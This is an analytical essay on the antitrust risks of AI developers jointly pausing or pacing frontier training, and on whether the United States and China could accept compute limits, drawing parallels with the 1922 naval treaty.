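The Supreme Court rejected that defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not need to decide whether the engineers were right about safety, because Congress had already chosen competition and courts could not consider an argument that competition itself was dangerous. The Court was applying the rule of reason, so AI developers might still lose even if a court did not treat their agreement as automatically illegal.

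Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the developers. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the argument would have to rest on the scale of the harm. A company's lawyers could not promise that a judge would accept it.

### Three ways to stop together

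If the heads of several developers secretly promised one another to stop training, a court would probably condemn the agreement outright, and the secrecy would suggest that they knew it was illegal. They could not sue a member who broke the promise, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts. Any of them could also report the others, since the Justice Department offers immunity to the first cartel member to confess.

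A shared safety standard is easier to defend than an agreement to pause, because industries often write standards and courts usually weigh their effects. But rivals can misuse a standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a competing plastic product. They said the plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court refused to shield them from liability.

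For AI, the legal risk of a shared standard depends largely on what it requires. Developers run little risk if they agree on how to test for dangerous abilities and then each decide what to do about the results. If they agree that nobody may train past a certain score, the agreement is an output limit, even if they call it a standard. Felstead finds the same range of risk in Alaga and Schuett's proposal for pausing when a model fails a safety test. Voluntary pauses raise little concern, and a formal agreement among developers raises the most. Separate contracts with a common auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

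A pause needs firm commitments, inspection and penalties to survive, but Felstead points out that these same features prove that an illegal agreement exists. Copying the naval treaty's ratio would worsen the legal problem, because developers who gave each company a fixed share of total training compute would be dividing up a market among themselves.

Companies can obey a limit ordered by government without breaking antitrust law, since obeying the law is not conspiring. They may also lobby together for such a law, a right the Supreme Court has protected since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961). But official encouragement alone does not make an agreement between companies lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices, and held that tacit approval by federal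 officials would not have made them immune.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

Four paying AI subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They filed in a federal court in California on September 18, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say those exchanges amounted to an agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for rules.

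The evidence of an agreement looks weak. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to offer facts that suggest an agreement, not just show that rivals behaved alike. Here the companies behaved differently: only two of the four are known to have halted any training, and they did so at different times. But an agreement can be illegal even if nobody carries it out, and the case shows how quickly public support for pacing can lead to a lawsuit against a developer.

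### Asking for permission

A developer could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. A favorable letter would lower the risk of prosecution, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, have been considering new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead would like the guidance to explain when a court should weigh the effects of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. The guidance would not bind private plaintiffs either.

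Only Congress can remove the antitrust risk completely. In 1984 it gave partial protection to companies that register a joint research venture. Courts judge their agreement by the rule of reason, and the companies pay only actual damages if they lose. Congress could offer similar terms for safety agreements that companies publish in full.

Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October developers had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the Trump administration thought they wanted protection from competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Altman said OpenAI did not need one to start giving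 the public more confidence in its safety. Developers can carry out audits and testing without an exemption, but they would probably need one to agree on a joint limit on training.

### Four options for a government limit

If the government sets the limit, it has to decide what to restrict. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written the week after the July letter, sets out four possibilities:

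1. **A temporary halt.** Developers would stop improving their models. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing to serve outside customers.
2. **Compute shares.** Developers would use at least 70 percent of their computing for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent to make models more capable.
3. **An age rule.** Developers could use AI in their research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier.
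4. **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company would have to stay below a legal maximum.

The project suggests starting with the halt as a stopgap and then choosing either compute shares or the age rule.

Compute shares would drastically change a developer's business. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic devoted only about a fifth of its computing spending to serving customers. To raise that share to 70 percent without changing the total, it would have had to spend three and a half times as much on serving them. If customer demand had not grown, it would have had to cut spending on research computing from $9.7 billion to about $1 billion.

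Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. Safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, so the project would require developers to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. If a company used that share to improve its own models, its competitors could read what it discovered. The project would start the safety share at about 5 percent, in case companies found a way around the rule.

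The risk ceiling limits the danger directly, but it is the hardest option to apply. The project gives the example of a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies worked for eighteen months, they would run that risk 54 times, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58 percent. The resulting 42 percent risk is close to the 40 percent the project thinks achievable while staying ahead of China, compared with 75 percent at full speed. These figures are guesses, and the companies would press assessors to make lower ones. A hostile government could also use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. The project first called this option its best guess at an ideal system, but by December it was arguing against relying on it for now and preferred to cap the computing used for AI research.

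### Amodei's proposed law

The outline that Amodei published on November 30 has five parts. Three would mainly give the public and the government more information. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, submit to testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and give embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The government could also block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

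The other two parts would slow development. One is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a markedly more capable model could help build its successors, and a qualified agency could extend that wait substantially. The other part would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates a similar delay for superintelligence. The total delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new model.

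Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement does not independently confirm them. If they are roughly right, the waiting period would provide about a third of the extra year that Amodei considers the minimum for greatly reducing the danger. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's own six-week training delay would provide only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

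The proposals have had little support outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misbehavior, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and independent board members oversee the whole process. The Accord is voluntary, but Trump called it morally binding. He also said AI companies should police themselves.

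The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to several at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aims to hold a board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

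The Accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor's findings might lead a company to delay a model, but the company would make that decision itself.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. They run little legal risk by discussing monitoring and audits. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, but the oil companies' case suggests that his involvement would not protect the signatories from private lawsuits if they used the meetings to agree on a slower pace of development.

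| Measure | Status | What it restricts | Pacing or oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | Proposed | All work on more capable models | A full stop |
| Compute shares | Proposed | Computing for research | Pacing |
| Nine-month age rule | Proposed | AI help with research | Pacing |
| Risk ceiling | Proposed | Work that assessors judge too dangerous | Pacing, if the assessors are strict |
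| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | Proposed | Use of a new model to build the next | Pacing |
| Amodei's power to block models | Proposed | Training, internal use or release | Pacing, if the government uses it |
| Amodei's assessments, tests and evaluators | Proposed | Nothing directly | Oversight |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nothing directly | Oversight |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Public release, for up to a month | Mainly oversight |

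The executive order in the last row lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for security risks before their release, Newsday reports. It could delay customers' access to a model, but the developer could keep using the model in its own research. As of early December 2026, every measure in the table that would reliably slow research was only a proposal.

### Who would gain from a freeze

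An ordinary cartel sells less of a product to charge more for it, whereas a freeze on new models would restrict quality. Customers could still buy as much of today's AI as they liked, but would wait longer for something better. A rule on compute shares might even lower prices for a while, because developers would have a lot of computing to sell.

The leader would gain most from a freeze that kept everyone in place. Ferguson suspects such a motive. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Trump has made almost the opposite complaint, that strong rules would bankrupt the companies. Either could be right, depending on the rule. Paperwork protects large companies because it costs about the same whatever a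 company's size. If audits cost $50 million a year, that would be less than a thousandth of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. A strict limit on frontier research would mostly restrict the large companies.

Compute shares could shut out newcomers, because a company that has not yet released a product has no customers and so cannot use 70 percent of its computing to serve them. The rule would have to exempt companies until they reached the frontier and then give them time to find customers. The age rule would hinder newcomers less, since they could do their research with the same nine-month-old models as everyone else, provided the owners of those models sold them access.

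Cartels tend to break down because each member can gain by cheating while the others comply. The threat of retaliation can deter cheating. Suppose each of the two developers in the earlier example earns 5 a quarter if both pause, 2 if both race, and 6 if it cheats while the other pauses. A developer that cheats gains 1 for each quarter its cheating stays hidden and loses 3 for each quarter that both race afterwards. In a two-year pause, a developer that cheated from the start would gain overall only if its cheating stayed hidden for more than six of the eight quarters.

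The threat of a renewed race may not deter cheating, for two reasons. First, if the pause has a fixed end, nobody can retaliate after its last quarter, so cheating is profitable in that quarter. Each developer can foresee this and has reason to cheat a quarter sooner, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. Second, the calculation assumes that the cheater keeps no lasting advantage. If its secret progress let it earn 5 or more a quarter in the race that followed, the threat would not deter it. The AI Futures Project similarly considers a voluntary agreement on acceptable risk very fragile, because one defector could send everyone back to racing.

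Outsiders can undermine a cartel even if every member keeps to the agreement. High prices attract new competitors, and in a freeze these would probably be the makers of open-weight models. The members would then have to let the newcomers join, match their progress, or find a way to keep them out, which competition law exists to prevent.

### A public rule with open entry

Supporters of regulation can answer part of the cartel objection. A law could apply the same published limit to any company whose models reached a certain level, without naming companies or assigning them shares. A newcomer could grow until it reached the limit, then face the same terms as the leader. The naval treaty, by contrast, fixed the ranking of five named powers. Unlike a private agreement, the law could also fine companies that exceeded the limit, and it would not need an antitrust exemption for companies to negotiate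 with one another.

The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit accept this distinction. So does Felstead, who considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely to pass soon. A statute would not stop large companies from lobbying for a limit that suited them, though Congress could make that harder by exempting small developers from the paperwork, letting an independent agency set the threshold, and requiring companies to publish what they ask of the agency. An American law also would not bind most foreign developers, who could keep training while American companies waited.

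## Whether the United States and China would accept fixed limits

The most important foreign AI developers are Chinese, and they could catch up if the United States held back its own companies for long. A lasting pause would therefore need China's agreement. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep a fleet 60 percent as large as America's, partly because the United States promised not to fortify Guam or the Philippines. China would also enter negotiations in the weaker position, but it is harder to see what the United States could offer it in return for accepting a lasting disadvantage.

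### How far behind China is

China's main shortage is chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms under two American policies. In the first, the United States sells China access to American computing power through American cloud companies. In the second, it stops chip smuggling and unregulated remote access, and withdraws Nvidia's licenses to sell its H200 chip to China. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have under each policy.

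| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China expands its chip production quickly | 2030, if it does so slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strictly enforced controls | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Without the stricter controls, the second scenario's gap in 2027 would be sixfold, so six is a reasonable round number for the near future.

A gap in chips can be converted roughly into a delay in capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that a model's quality depends mainly on training compute, because each country quickly learns or steals the other's better methods. Suppose this is right, and that both countries devote the same share of their chips to training. At the growth rates estimated in 2024, more chips and better algorithms together were worth a 13.5-fold increase in compute each year. A country with a sixth of the compute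 would then be about eight months behind:

log 6 ÷ log 13.5 ≈ 0.69 years

That is close to the six months Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. The true delay could be longer if American companies have become better at keeping their methods secret.

### What could take the place of the island bases

Japan could accept fewer ships than the United States because a fleet becomes weaker the farther it sails from its docks. Distance does not weaken AI in this way, since a model running in Virginia can be used to attack a Chinese computer network as easily as one running in Guam. The United States therefore cannot make its lead less threatening by keeping its data centers far from China.

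The most literal parallel would be an American concession over Taiwan, but that would risk the supply of Taiwanese chips on which America's lead depends.

Access to American chips is a more practical offer, though Beijing may not value it highly. The Trump administration lifted its ban on H200 sales in January 2026. Months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no sale was final and that Chinese policy was an obstacle, according to The Washington Times. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips. The companies evidently want them more than their government does. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* gives a likely reason: Beijing is trying to become self-sufficient rather than depend on American technology.

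The United States could also promise not to use AI in certain ways. Lonergan (2026) observes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China sees AI as a possible danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international stability. China might therefore value a promise not to use AI against its government or nuclear command. But it could not easily check what American intelligence agencies were doing with a model, whereas it could watch Guam for new docks.

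None of these offers does as much for China as the freeze on fortifications did for Japan. China would probably need better terms in the limits themselves.

### What Chinese officials and commentators say

The Chinese government criticized Amodei's essay calling for slower AI development. On September 14, two days after he published it, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would obstruct sound global governance (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The commerce ministry described the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

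The same essay had called for Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and for action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in the state-run Global Times, made the fair objection that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

Other articles in the newspaper make the same complaint about the whole American debate. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts say that Americans who want to slow down and those who do not are equally intent on containing China. Experts in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, add that winning the race would not protect the winner from AI's dangers. Because the newspaper selects experts who support the official line,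 these articles are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what its officials privately think.

Li Yuhua gives the fullest Chinese account of the companies' motives in Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026). The title compares the slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history where the host's side planned to murder a guest. Li thinks OpenAI wants relief from the cost of the race, and calls the leading developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma. If they all released models less often, each could earn money from its current products for longer and put off the next round of spending.

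Li sees the rules of a joint slowdown as a trap for China. The slowdown would need model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification. American companies already have standards for these, which could become the international template and limit China's room to catch up. If China refused to join, Americans could accuse it of shirking responsibility for safety. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a similar warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

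China could answer part of this objection by helping to write the tests. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would give American and Chinese inspectors equal power to refuse a training run. Beijing might care as much about sharing control of the rules as about the limits they set.

The Chinese government has acknowledged that AI poses dangers. In a 2021 position paper quoted by Lonergan, it warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. After President Xi Jinping met Trump in September 2026, the government stated that "AI must be kept under human control" and that China and the United States could jointly prevent its misuse. The wording about human control echoed a 2024 agreement between the two countries on decisions to use nuclear weapons.

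China's stated worries about AI don't commit it to slowing down, and a government can fear a technology and still want to lead in it. China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. But the worries make it harder to argue that Beijing would reject any limit because it sees nothing to fear. In September, the two ministries condemned a slowdown that came with tighter chip controls, but their statements don't show how China would respond to a limit that applied equally to both countries.

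### What the two governments have agreed

The American government has been no keener on a slowdown. On the day Guo complained of fear-mongering, Trump wrote that the only guardrails the United States needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would end the country's advantage over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable for what they built but also thought it important to stay ahead. Altman tried to flatter Trump and Xi Jinping into a deal on AI safety, telling Fortune that they could win the Nobel Peace Prize for one.

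When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, which was due to meet by November. The two governments had held no official talks on AI safety in the previous two years.

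If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, for example, Washington could use the incident channel to explain what had happened before Beijing took it for an attack. Bessent described the aim as greater transparency between the two leading AI powers. But Lonergan points out that these arrangements limit neither country's development and include no verification or enforcement, so they are confidence-building measures, not arms control.

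Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for their third summit of the year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also extended their trade truce and discussed about $60 billion in tariff cuts. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump had said two months earlier that a clever president was enough of a guardrail, so agreeing to others was a change in his position, but none of the terms made public would slow a training run.

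Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, doubts that Washington would accept a freeze it could not check, or that Beijing would pause while American companies led. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that rivals can adopt some restraints without trusting each other, because each gains from them whatever the other does. His two main examples are human control over lethal decisions and communication in a crisis. A military needs control of its own weapons even if its enemy has broken every promise. But a country that pauses AI development while its rival continues falls behind.

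The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, did not expect a treaty from the September talks either, but it wanted them to explore pacing. It argued that a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than trust, and that important groups may not work on the idea until one of the governments shows interest. The Atlantic Council was similarly undecided in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title includes advice not to count them out.

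### Salib's proposal to threaten trade

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that China will reject any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. It therefore recommends that the United States seek a mutual deal and be ready to threaten "throttling", or restrictions on trade. The threat could make a deal more attractive to China by making the alternative worse.

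The claim about second place has good support. Besides the official statements, Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a meeting in Beijing at which an American visitor mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had built up nuclear cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," his Chinese counterpart replied. However, governments overstate their minimum terms before a negotiation. Japan, for example, signed for 60 percent after its navy had insisted on 70.

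Rhodium's projections suggest what throttling could achieve if it meant strict chip controls. If Beijing thought its chip production was equally likely to expand quickly or slowly, it could expect an average of 27 percent of American computing power by 2030 under looser American controls (a third if production expanded quickly, a fifth if slowly). Under strict controls, the average would be 13 percent (a fifth or a seventeenth). A freeze at the current gap would give it about 17 percent, so China would do better to refuse the freeze if it expected loose controls and to accept it if it expected strict ones.

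This simple comparison supports Salib's point that a threat could change China's answer, but the result depends on how confident Beijing is in its own industry. If Beijing put the chance of rapid expansion above about 76 percent, it would expect more than 17 percent of computing power even under strict controls and would still refuse. It might also care about things other than its share, such as not giving in to a threat.

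A wider threat against trade would be harder to carry out than controls on chips, which put pressure on China where it is weakest. China has reduced its reliance on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* explains, so it could retaliate from a strong position. American companies would suffer too. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a complete break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years.

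China would also have to believe that the United States would impose restrictions if it refused and lift them if it signed. It has reason to doubt both. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* calls American technology policy erratic and accuses the administration of auctioning access to the highest bidder. The government allowed H200 sales in January, then tightened its chip controls in November, days before the Shenzhen summit. The new rule stops Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centers and requires more licenses for exports to five countries with a high risk of smuggling. Rhodium expects policy to keep wavering, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation.

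China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the rule, so tighter controls do not necessarily end talks. The controls did not produce a limit on AI either, but nobody has reported that Washington offered to lift the rule in exchange for one.

The proposal's greatest weakness is that China could respond to pressure by making more of its own chips. Amir notes that within a year of the United States tightening export controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips for Huawei phones, which the controls were supposed to prevent. Jensen Huang makes the same argument against restrictions. The threat of tighter controls works best while China still needs foreign technology, but each time the United States carries it out, China has more reason to stop depending on that technology.

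In 1921 the United States could threaten to finish fifteen half-built warships if the naval talks failed, and offer to scrap them if the talks succeeded. It could use chip controls as leverage with China in the same way, but only if it were willing to lift some of them.

### Keeping the controls, or pausing first

Amodei proposes that the United States work with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the incident hotline but insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In his view, the controls make it safe for the United States to slow down because they keep China from using the time to overtake it. Rhodium argues that if AI that builds its own successors is as powerful as Anthropic believes, the United States can safely pace itself only if China slows down too.

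By the same conversion as before, a twelvefold gap in chips would give the United States a lead of about eleven and a half months, three months more than a sixfold gap. Even a seventeenfold gap would give it only about thirteen months. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research, so strict controls might provide the one-year minimum, but only if Chinese chip production grew slowly and the United States used up its whole lead.

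A policy that stays in place whatever China does also gives China no reason to sign. Amodei could reply that China would still benefit from a safety agreement because it faces the same dangers. That might persuade China to share test results or report incidents, but probably not to accept a limit on its AI development while the controls slow it further. The administration has so far tightened controls without slowing American companies, which is the half of Amodei's plan that Beijing most dislikes.

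Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He believes safety will take many years of slower development, far more than America's lead allows, so an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The deal might resemble his group's Plan A or the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China by other means.

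If the United States paused first, that would be strong evidence of good faith, and it would answer the Chinese complaint that Americans urge restraint while racing ahead. It could also slow China somewhat because, as the AI Futures Project points out, Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If half of China's progress came from drawing on those models, the United States could pause for up to sixteen months before losing an eight-month lead.

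Britain's unilateral pause after the First World War failed, which suggests that pausing alone is risky. Hughes took less of a risk in 1921 by making American cuts conditional on British and Japanese ones. An American president could do the same with AI by announcing a date on which American companies would stop large training runs if China agreed to stop too. That would be a weaker signal than stopping at once, but a government that fears losing its lead is more likely to try it.

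| | Salib | Amodei | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States does first | Threatens restrictions | Keeps controls and paces its own companies | Pauses AI research |
| Purpose of chip controls | To be exchanged for a deal | To protect the American lead | To slow China if talks fail |
| Main risk | China builds its own supply | China sees only containment | China uses the pause to catch up |

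The three approaches are partly compatible. The United States could combine a short pause with an offer to relax specific controls once inspectors had confirmed that China was complying. It would have to decide in advance which controls it could do without.

### Equal caps, a ratio or a freeze

Negotiators could set equal limits, set proportional limits, or freeze both countries at their current levels, and the effects would be very different.

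An equal cap on the size of models either country could train would most help the country that is behind. The American lead in the largest models would disappear once Chinese developers reached the cap. They could probably reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations, because about 32,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their full 16-bit speed could complete a training run of that size in three months. The United States would still have far more chips for running experiments and serving customers. An equal limit on the total number of chips would be much harder for the United States to accept, since it would have to switch off five-sixths of its own or wait for China to acquire six times as many.

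A ratio would let each country own a fixed share of the world's computing power. Hughes based his ratio on existing strength. The same principle would give China about 17 percent of the American total, far below the 60 percent that Japan's admirals found humiliating. For China to reach 60 percent without adding chips, the United States would have to switch off 72 percent of its own. A ratio would also save money only if it came with a ceiling, because at six to one, every chip that China added would entitle the United States to six more.

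AI Frontiers proposes a ratio that would not need China's signature. The United States would sell China chips about as good as the ones China can make, but only enough of them to keep a fixed lead in total computing power. If the United States had 600 units of computing power, China had 100, and Washington wanted a lead of four to one, it would sell China 50 units to bring its total to 150. If Chinese factories added 20 units of their own, Washington would sell only 30. The arrangement would stop working once China could make more than its share, because Washington would have no sales left to cut.

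A **freeze** at current levels looks neutral but would favor the leader. If neither country added computing power, both would improve only through better algorithms. At a threefold gain in efficiency each year, China would need about 20 months to make up for having a sixth of the compute, instead of eight:

log 6 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.63 years

A freeze would therefore keep the gap in chips the same and eventually more than double the delay in capability.

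| Limit | Who gains most | Would the United States sign? | Would China sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap on each training run | China | Only if it feared AI more than it feared losing its lead | Plausibly, if it helped to set the rules |
| Fixed ratio of about 6 to 1 | United States | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Ratio that narrows over time | Depends on the schedule | Possibly, for a short agreement | Possibly |
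| Freeze at current levels | United States | More readily than an equal cap | Only under heavy pressure |

The table includes a narrowing ratio because Salib's objection is about *permanent* second place. If the agreement started at six to one and moved to three to one by 2030, China would end up where it might have been under loose American controls, without relying on its own chip factories. Americans would object that they were helping China catch up. A fixed term, such as Finke's five years, would also make second place temporary and might be easier for Congress to accept.

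The 1922 treaty used two of these methods together. It limited every signatory's new battleships to 35,000 tons each and set each country's total tonnage by the ratio. An AI agreement could set one limit for every training run and a separate limit for each country's stock of chips. China could then say its best models were allowed to be as good as anyone's, and the United States could say it still had more computing power. This would be the easiest version for both governments to defend at home, though neither has proposed it.

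Inspectors would still have to confirm that neither country was training models in secret, and a change in the chip gap in either direction would strain a signed agreement. If Chinese chip factories did well, China could decide, as Japan did in 1934, that it had outgrown its share. If the gap instead widened to seventeenfold because those factories did badly, American politicians would ask why the United States should keep limiting itself when China could no longer catch up.
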